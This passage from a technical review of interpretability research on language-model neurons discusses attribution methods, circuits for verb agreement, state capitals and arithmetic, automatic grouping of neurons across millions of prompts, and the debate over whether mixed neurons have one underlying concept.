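The frozen copy holds constant how much each attention head attends to each token, the number by which a normalisation divides, and the factor by which Swish multiplies its input. For example, Swish multiplies an input of 3 by about 0.95, which gives 2.86. Its slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the slope would give an attribution of 3.26, which is more than the output. With the factor frozen, the attribution equals the output.

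RelP makes one more correction for gated neurons. If a neuron's linear input is 2, its activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7. The gradient method attributes 5.7 to the gate input and another 5.7 to the linear input, which is twice the real total, so RelP halves both. Without this step, the attribution would double at every gated MLP along a path and be eight times too large after three.

The frozen copy doesn't capture any effect a neuron has on the answer by changing which tokens an attention head attends to. It also doesn't capture the effect an entropy neuron has through the final normalisation. But the team used the copy only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model, so leaving out anything important to the task should have lowered the circuits' faithfulness.

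RelP's advantage may also be limited to small units. On a benchmark for locating circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random choices.

### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

The main test used a standard set of subject-verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. Each task pairs a sentence with a copy in which one noun is switched from singular to plural or the reverse, which changes the correct verb form.

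| Original | Changed copy | Right verbs |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | The parent | are / is |
| The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

For each task, Arora and colleagues scored the units on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. They compared neurons with the coordinates of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream, and with published sparse autoencoders for the same three places.

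With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features. With RelP, this gap disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron is counted once for each token position where it appears in the circuit, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

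Circuits made of neurons were also considerably smaller than the alternatives when the team selected units without the changed copies and used 0 as the baseline for each activation. This matters because nobody knows how to write matching pairs for most behaviours. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons again did far better than output coordinates and almost as well as dictionary features.

These results are strong evidence against using MLP outputs to represent neurons. They are weaker evidence about dictionaries, because none of the autoencoders decomposed the hidden layer's activations. A dictionary trained on Llama's hidden activations, like the one Bricken and colleagues made for a one-layer model, might give even smaller circuits.

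The agreement test did not include transcoders either. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders, but Arora and colleagues object that the neurons in that comparison were selected by activation size and never by attribution. The objection is reasonable, since a neuron can have a large activation but little effect on the answer. It does not affect transcoders' advantage on specific two-word phrases.

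An agreement circuit of 200 units is also much larger than the pair of number units in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM. The team examined a circuit with 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the word after it, the circuit mostly had neurons from the middle layers, including several that tracked whether the noun was singular or plural. Just before the verb, it had neurons from the last layers, including several for the verb's number. One neuron in layer 17 activated positively on plural nouns in several languages.

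Other neurons had two roles. For example, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject has negative activations on English plural subjects and positive activations on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to". Its automatic descriptions from Transluce's database mention the Portuguese word "podem" for one sign and "direct references to objects or concepts" for the other. The second description doesn't indicate that the neuron has anything to do with plurals.

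The connections between neurons are even harder to survey. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. A circuit can therefore be a very small part of the model and still be far too large for anyone to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to identify the state as Texas and its capital as Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, to find features for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this form.

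They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five largest logits, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, they chose by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues. The groups were "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "say a capital" (4), "say Austin" (3), "Dallas" (2) and "Texas" (2).

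The group names suit this question, but they describe some of the neurons poorly. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A "say Austin" neuron is labeled as promoting or responding to words ending in "un". Such neurons can contribute to the right answer here and do something else in other text.

To test the groups, the team multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's most likely answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if these neurons carry the intermediate step. The "state" group was the only one that never changed the top answer when steered. The model may not need a separate signal for "state" once it has found Texas, or neurons outside the group may supply it.

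The changes for the other five groups matched the groups' names, but the researchers had a lot of freedom in this test because they chose a factor for each group. Multiplying an activation by −4 can also produce a value that never occurs on ordinary text. The researchers did not report steering random groups of the same size for comparison.

Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8,079 in layer 23, which is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most of them, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". By contrast, Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where swapping one neuron changed the answer as expected.

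This is better evidence than steering the groups, because the effect recurred across questions and did not require extreme factors. The result also agrees with work on dictionary features. In an example from *The Residual Stream*, by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, suppressing the "capital" step for the Dallas question also produces "Texas". But all 50 questions concern American states, so the experiment does not show whether the neuron helps with the capitals of countries, or with other questions whose answers are cities.

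The choice of 23 neurons out of 257 is a more serious limitation. The other 234 also passed the threshold, and the selection favoured neurons that already seemed to fit the explanation. The steering results support the roles of some of the chosen neurons but provide no evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

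The team also excluded 12 neurons from every circuit because they were always active and did not seem to carry information about any particular task. Their high scores may come partly from the choice of target, the sum of the five largest logits. Adding the same amount to every logit raises this sum but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a neuron with only this effect would get a high score without influencing the answer. The agreement test avoids this problem by using a difference between two logits.

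But the excluded neurons seem more informative in some tasks than in others. Seven of the 12 reappear in a separate test of how the model infers a user's gender, each with an average attribution of roughly 3% to 14%. Their attributions were usually lower when the answer was "non-binary" than when it was "male" or "female". Excluding these neurons made the circuits easier to read, but it may also have removed something the model uses.

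### Last digits and opposites

Arora and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

With so many neurons to choose from, some might separate the sums by chance. To check this, the team repeated the search for remainders after division by other numbers, such as 3 or 7, which should not matter to a model that writes numbers in base ten. They found almost nothing except one neuron for odd and even sums and one for divisibility by 5, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to be due to chance.

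Attribution can be misleading here, however, because it measures a neuron's effect on the five most likely answers, which change with the sum. A neuron that is equally active on every problem and always promotes numbers ending in 7 would still have its highest attribution when the likely answers include a number ending in 7, even though it does not distinguish the sums. The attribution patterns alone cannot rule this out. But Nikankin and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, had already found neurons for the same arithmetic properties, so the changing answers are unlikely to explain all of the patterns.

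The automatic descriptions mostly missed these roles. The neuron for sums ending in 1 has a description about the word "and" before lists. The description for one neuron associated with 7 at least includes that digit, since it mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in text about American presidents.

Some steps of a task don't have their own neuron. When the model had to name the opposites of six words in nine languages, the team found hundreds of neurons associated with a particular language and dozens associated with meanings such as "hot" or properties such as temperature. They found none that represented "opposite of" across all the prompts, and none that controlled the output language by itself.

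The independent project *do we need sparsity afterall*, which took about 20 hours, tested neurons in Gemma 2 2B. Neurons with a large effect on the model's answer often had activations that were easy to interpret across prompts, for instance because they tracked a particular person or thing. The project concludes that a sparse dictionary helps with this kind of analysis but is not strictly necessary.

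### Grouping neurons automatically

Choosing neurons by hand is slow and lets the researcher's expectations shape the result. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate both the grouping and the labelling. For every neuron in a circuit, they computed an attribution profile, which estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer.

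Earlier labels relied mainly on the text around a neuron's highest activations and on the tokens its output vector directly promotes. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often affect predictions at later positions. For more than half of the predictions, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier token. A label based only on nearby text and direct effects would leave out both the distant text that activates a neuron and its effects on later predictions.

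Two neurons belong in the same group if both parts of their profiles are similar. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of their input parts and $b$ that of their output parts, with negative values set to 0. The combined similarity on one prompt is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so $a$ is 0.9, but one makes "Austin" more likely and the other makes it less likely. Then $b$ is 0, and so is $S$, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45. Keeping such neurons in separate groups matters for steering, because their effects would partly cancel if they were steered together. An algorithm then divides the neurons into groups by their average similarity over the prompts.

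The researchers set the number of groups to 64 by hand for the state capital questions. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. But the groups were not clearly separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means well-separated ones, so many neurons could probably have gone into a different group.

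Language models then write 20 descriptions of each part of a group's profile, and the system keeps the best-scoring one. Arora and colleagues compared the system's descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. The score is a correlation, as in OpenAI's work, but for profiles instead of activations. For inputs, the expert and the system both averaged about 0.78. For outputs, the system averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65. But the system used the same score to select its descriptions, so its higher score for outputs does not show that people would find them more accurate.

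The ablations are more informative. The unaltered model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group to zero had these effects:

| Automatic label of the group | Result of setting it to zero |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| Not southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

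"Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the model apparently still predicts a state capital but has less information about which state. Setting most other groups to zero barely changed the top answers, so the large effects depend on which group is removed. Arora and colleagues also used the method on prompts that lead the model to give harmful medical advice, and found groups that strongly affected how often it did so.

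*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model sorts the descriptions of a circuit's units into groups. It reports that this costs 3 to 6 cents for a circuit of about 80 units and 61 cents for one of about 585, and that automated scores rate the groups as interpretable as those made by people. The low cost made it possible to label circuits for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and search them for surprising behaviour. However, a neuron with a wrong description could easily end up in the wrong group, such as a neuron for sums ending in 1 whose description is about the word "and". The paper sensibly treats the resulting circuits as hypotheses to test.

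### How many earlier units determine a neuron's activation

A circuit shows which neurons matter for one answer, but not what generally makes a neuron active. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, used varied text to study what activates each MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and a small Qwen model. The residual stream is a running sum, so a neuron's input before the nonlinearity is also a sum. It has one term for each earlier neuron and each coordinate of the attention layers' activations, plus terms for the token and its position.

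Knittel and Pfister rank the earlier units by how much their terms vary:

$$R = (w \cdot u)^2\, \text{Var}(\hat{c})$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's input weights, $u$ is the earlier unit's output vector, and $\hat{c}$ is that unit's activation after normalisation. A unit ranks high if it writes in a direction the neuron reads and its activation varies a lot. For example, a unit with a dot product of 0.5 and a variance of 4 scores 1, while one with a dot product of 0.1 and a variance of 16 scores 0.16.

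They then kept the highest-ranked units for each neuron and fixed the rest at their averages. Keeping 5% of the earlier units was enough to predict whether the neuron was clearly active with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. With 10% or more, the predicted inputs also closely followed the real ones. Randomly selected units did much worse, with an AUC between about 0.7 and 0.86 even when 25% were kept.

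Small errors in each neuron could still add up over many layers, so the researchers applied all the selections at once throughout the model. Its predictions barely got worse when each neuron kept a moderate share of its inputs, such as 75%. With fewer inputs the errors grew, and choosing units separately for each neuron gradually lost its advantage over keeping the same high-variance units for all of them. The advantage disappeared between 10% and 5% of inputs in the two smaller GPT-2 models, at around 15% in the two larger ones and between 25% and 15% in Qwen.

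A neuron halfway through GPT-2 XL has about 192,000 earlier neurons and attention coordinates, so even 5% of them is about 9,600. Fewer matter on any one input, because most neurons are nearly inactive at a given token. Knittel and Pfister estimate that if a neuron depends on 10% of earlier neurons and 5% of those are active, only 0.5% contribute noticeably. In GPT-2 XL, that would still be about 770 neurons.

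The selected units are enough to reproduce a neuron's activation, but they may not be necessary, since the experiment did not test removing them while keeping the others. Knittel and Pfister note that a better ranking, or one that adapts to each input, might find smaller sets. The largest model they tested has 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether neurons in Llama 3.1 8B depend on a similarly small share of earlier units.

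## Small groups of neurons found across ten million prompts

Arora and colleagues began with specific tasks, such as verb agreement and state capitals, so they could find neurons only for behaviours that somebody had thought to test. In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues instead first searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together on ordinary text, then asked what each group does. They checked their method on arithmetic, where earlier studies had already identified the neurons.

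### Neurons that add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules, each carried out by a few neurons. A rule might detect that a number in the problem lies in a certain range. The team assigned one neuron in layer 30 to two rules about the answer, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results that match "005". Its output vector promotes "5", "05" and "005", but also "948" and "891", so the neuron alone would not reliably indicate the answer. Such rules can still be accurate in combination. If some neurons promote the numbers from 20 to 29 and others promote numbers ending in 2, 22 is the only number that both groups promote.

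Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model plain sums such as "6+8=" and questions about weekdays, hours and months, such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than moving around a circle of 12 as the repeating months might suggest.

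To show this, they found the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer and copied the values along them from a question about months into an unrelated sum. The model then usually answered the sum with 14, or sometimes with 114. For 63% of the questions that the model gets wrong, such as which month is 20 months after October, the copied values still produced the correct total (30 in this example), so the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

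The addition happens mainly in the MLP of layer 18. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of the length of each neuron's output vector lies within the 16 dimensions that carry the answer to a sum, and kept the neurons that scored above 0.4. A random vector would score about 0.06, because the stream has 4,096 dimensions. This left 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. All but one of the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

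Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86%. The new errors were mostly in sums of two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons that the model uses for those sums.

The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls regularly as the total increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) had reported periodic patterns in how an older model, GPT-J, represents the numbers from 0 to 99. A period turns a number into an angle. With a period of 10, for example, 22 is 2.2 full turns, which leaves an angle of 72 degrees.

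| Period | Angle for 22 | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 72° | 36° |
| 20 | 36° | 18° |
| 100 | 79.2° | 3.6° |

A period of 100 gives every number below 100 its own position on the circle, but 22 is very close to 21 and 23. A period of 2 puts both neighbours on the opposite side of the circle from 22. Two of the 28 neurons have this period. When Feucht and colleagues set only those two to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or even when it was odd.

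Gated neurons suit this task because they multiply two inputs. In questions about hours, neuron 8,887 has a gate input that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and a linear input that responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Their product is largest when both are true, as in "six hours after 15:00". In questions about hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons similarly use one input for the starting point and the other for the amount to add. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points at the angle of the right answer.

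Another neuron, 8,409, responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seventeen hours after 16:00 and seven months after June. It tracks the same last digits, 6 and 7, each time, though someone who saw only a few passages might think it had several unrelated meanings. The evidence comes from one model and covers only addition, so nobody yet knows whether the same neurons also handle subtraction, such as finding the month four months before July.

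### Finding groups without choosing a task

Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely next token, $\hat{y}$, and gave every neuron a score at the last position:

$$a = \left| h\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activation. If $h$ is 2 and each extra unit of activation raises the log-probability by 0.1, the score is 0.2. The score estimates how much the log-probability would change without the neuron.

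The score recovered many of the known arithmetic neurons. On plain sums, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had identified. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 they had linked to that task. Forty neurons chosen at random would usually include none.

The team then kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for every prompt and counted how often each pair appeared together. The raw count is misleading because neurons that appear often will also appear together often. Two neurons that each appear for 10,000 of the ten million prompts would appear together about 10 times by chance, so 500 joint appearances would be strong evidence of a connection. If each appeared for a million prompts, about 100,000 joint appearances would be expected by chance, and 500 more would be weak evidence. Shilov and colleagues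 therefore linked two neurons only if their count was at least eight standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

The Leiden algorithm divided the resulting graph into groups of strongly linked neurons. It puts each neuron in exactly one group, and a setting controls how large the groups tend to be. No single value of this setting worked for every behaviour, so the team pooled the groups from six values and kept those with at most 128 neurons. They treated 17 "always on" neurons separately because these were among the top five in their layer for more than 20% of prompts.

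Neurons that matter on the same prompts need not do anything together, so the team tested each group by intervention on another ten million prompts. They chose some or all of the layers that contain the group's neurons, set certain neurons in those layers to zero at the last position, and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction. A group had to pass three tests in the same layers:

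| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means that it fell to about 82%. The layer necessity test excludes prompts on which the chosen layers hardly matter, because almost any group of neurons would look sufficient on them.

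### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The clearest group promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This shows that the group does little else, but not how often it is involved when "an" appears. To find out, Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the group had passed on them.

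Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for instance, the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article "an". Removing six random neurons hardly affected most predictions. When the team removed all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four always-on neurons, the median divergence was only 0.053.

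The group matters less in common expressions. After "to give you an", the model can predict "example" without the group, presumably because other neurons encode the phrase.

Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in the six layers, which gave a median of 3.15. Some of the other neurons may push towards words like "crucial" when nothing opposes them. The attention layers kept working throughout, as they did in Arora and colleagues' tests. Here, the MLPs of the other 26 layers also kept working.

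To see what each of the six neurons contributes, the team tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing them. They used 100 prompts on which all six neurons together had passed, and left only the always-on neurons active in the rest of these layers.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
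| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, but the other five can almost completely make up for its removal. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Removing units one at a time, as Lakretz and colleagues did to find the number units in an LSTM, can miss this kind of redundancy. Here it would have suggested that none of the six neurons matters.

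Other groups are less redundant. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model normally repeats "Delta" after "should check the", but without the group it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence for this group from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence of 7.37 would mean the token's probability had fallen below 0.1%. The group may depend on attention heads that find the earlier name, but the team did not test this.

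### What the groups do and how much they cover

The search found thousands of groups. The examples below show the model's most likely next token before and after the team removed a group.

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | so that there | are | is |
| Detect a plural "-s" | 9 | Finally, some NGOs | are | leaders |
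| Addition | 8 | are 43 active cases (40 at the border and | three | four |
| Multiplication | 42 | 799 = 17 x | 47 | 43 |
| Promote "each other" | 6 | farmers often come together to help | each | their |

Another group, of only two neurons, makes the word "fraction" less likely. Without these neurons, the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" rose from 21% to 74%. A list of passages that activate them might never reveal this effect, because the word becomes likely only when they are missing.

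At least one group passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. A prompt counts if a group accounts for the contribution of just one of the model's 32 MLP layers, so 10.3% is not the share of the model's predictions that the groups explain. The share of prompts falls to 8.7% if one group has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons account for at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

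Some of this coverage could arise by chance, since the team tried thousands of groups in many combinations of layers. In a separate run with one million prompts, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping every group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. A shuffled group can probably pass if it contains one neuron that is decisive by itself, like the copying neuron in layer 23. The difference of about seven percentage points is therefore better evidence that the search finds real groups than the 10.3% is. Chance is a less plausible explanation for a group that accounts for twelve layers at once.

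The same run supports Arora and colleagues' objection to earlier comparisons, which had selected neurons by activation size. When Shilov and colleagues built groups from activation size alone, coverage was 2.72%, no better than with shuffled groups.

The team had a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, sort 5,281 groups by the kind of behaviour they support. These were all the groups from one setting that had passed on at least ten prompts. A prompt counts as covered if at least one of these groups passed on it.

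| Behaviour | Share of covered prompts (%) | Share of groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| Suppressing a token | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| Formatting | 19.4 | 9.3 |
| Grammar | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Completing a word | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Vocabulary of one topic | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Anything else | 2.5 | 5.3 |

A few grammar groups cover many prompts because agreement appears often, while any one common phrase appears in few prompts. The groups from this setting covered 5.7% of all prompts, and those for retrieval and computation (including arithmetic, copying and recalling facts) covered fewer than two prompts in a thousand. A language model wrote the labels, and Shilov and colleagues warn that they may be wrong or too broad, problems that Huang and colleagues found in automatic explanations of neurons.

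Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may reserve a few neurons for calculations that come up often and need an exact answer, because sharing those neurons with other functions would cause errors. They did not test this, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

The search could have missed other groups. It looks only at the last position of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they appear and others may add them at the end, but the method can find only the neurons active at the end. The algorithm also cannot put a neuron in two groups at the same setting, although one neuron may take part in several calculations. Keeping only five neurons per layer for each prompt may also break up larger groups. The addition group has eight neurons over two layers, whereas Feucht and colleagues found 28 in layer 18 alone. The share of the model that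 works through small groups of neurons could therefore be higher than the coverage figures.

### Whether mixed neurons have one underlying concept

A group can have a clear role even if each of its neurons also does other things. Nick Cammarata went further in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons with apparently unrelated meanings really have one central concept, and that researchers had not looked hard enough for it. Cammarata had helped write both *Zoom In* and OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, whose conclusions he was now disputing. Shilov and colleagues cite the essay as a reason for studying neurons directly.

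He calls the underlying pattern recursive generalisation. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy" and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Each step is related to the one before, although the final phrase does not contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, features that share a neuron need not be related.

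Cammarata's main example is the neuron for cats and cars in the image classifier InceptionV1. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says the network has more than a hundred neurons for poses or shapes that different objects share. If so, some of the dog neurons that carry information about cars in *Zoom In* may also detect a shared pose.

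The additional pictures make this more convincing than the new label alone. People can find something in common between almost any two things, as annotators did when they saw patterns in random sets of sentences. A description that also predicts which other pictures activate the neuron is much harder to invent. Cammarata originally said that it was not a cat and car neuron, but HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make the weaker claim that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

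Cammarata's evidence for language models includes a neuron that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr". Any link is less obvious for the neuron in a small Pythia model that responds to "prime factors" and to the start of a German word. Cammarata accepts that some neurons are mixed because a network learned badly, and he expects neurons in larger models to be narrower.

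Cammarata used two audits to estimate how common the pattern is. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% that researchers could interpret in 2023. In Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, and that he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations. If so, a neuron with one meaning on each side counts as two clear poles, even if the two meanings are unrelated.

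With a sample of 500 neurons, the 70% figure should be within about four percentage points of what the same judgements would give for the whole model. The definition matters far more than this sampling error. In OpenAI's study, about 1.5% of neurons had an explanation that scored above 0.718, so the 1.7% probably counts explanations that reached a fixed score of about that. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fall short of such a score, for example because the explanation is badly worded. thezvi also points out that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% compares two different things, and considers the work valuable but partly overstated.

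A high share of neurons that respond mainly to one concept would not rule out superposition either. Many of the mixed neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks would also seem to respond mainly to one feature, because that feature had far more weight than the others. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether a neuron's weaker activations are related to its main concept, or follow neurons through training to see whether each new meaning develops from an older one.

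*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) may provide some of this evidence. According to Shilov and colleagues, the team found sparse computation by neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote short descriptions that predict the neurons' strong activations. Predicting strong activations would support the claim that neurons have a main function, but predicting weaker ones is a harder test.

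IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about what "polysemantic" should mean. If a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", the link between them may explain why, but someone who sees only that the neuron is active cannot tell which one is in the text.

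Nanda also doubts that labels for individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because a group of neurons can represent something that none of them represents alone. The three Pythia neurons that jointly identify "social security" are a small example. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he does not claim to have explained every mixed neuron in every model.

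Cammarata, most of Shilov's team and several of the researchers behind *Arithmetic in the Wild* work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Goodfire benefits if customers and investors believe that models can be understood. That doesn't have to be through neurons, and its chief executive promoted results from sparse autoencoders in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Still, Goodfire's interest is a good reason to want outside researchers to repeat the audits, using a definition of "one main job" that they fix in advance.
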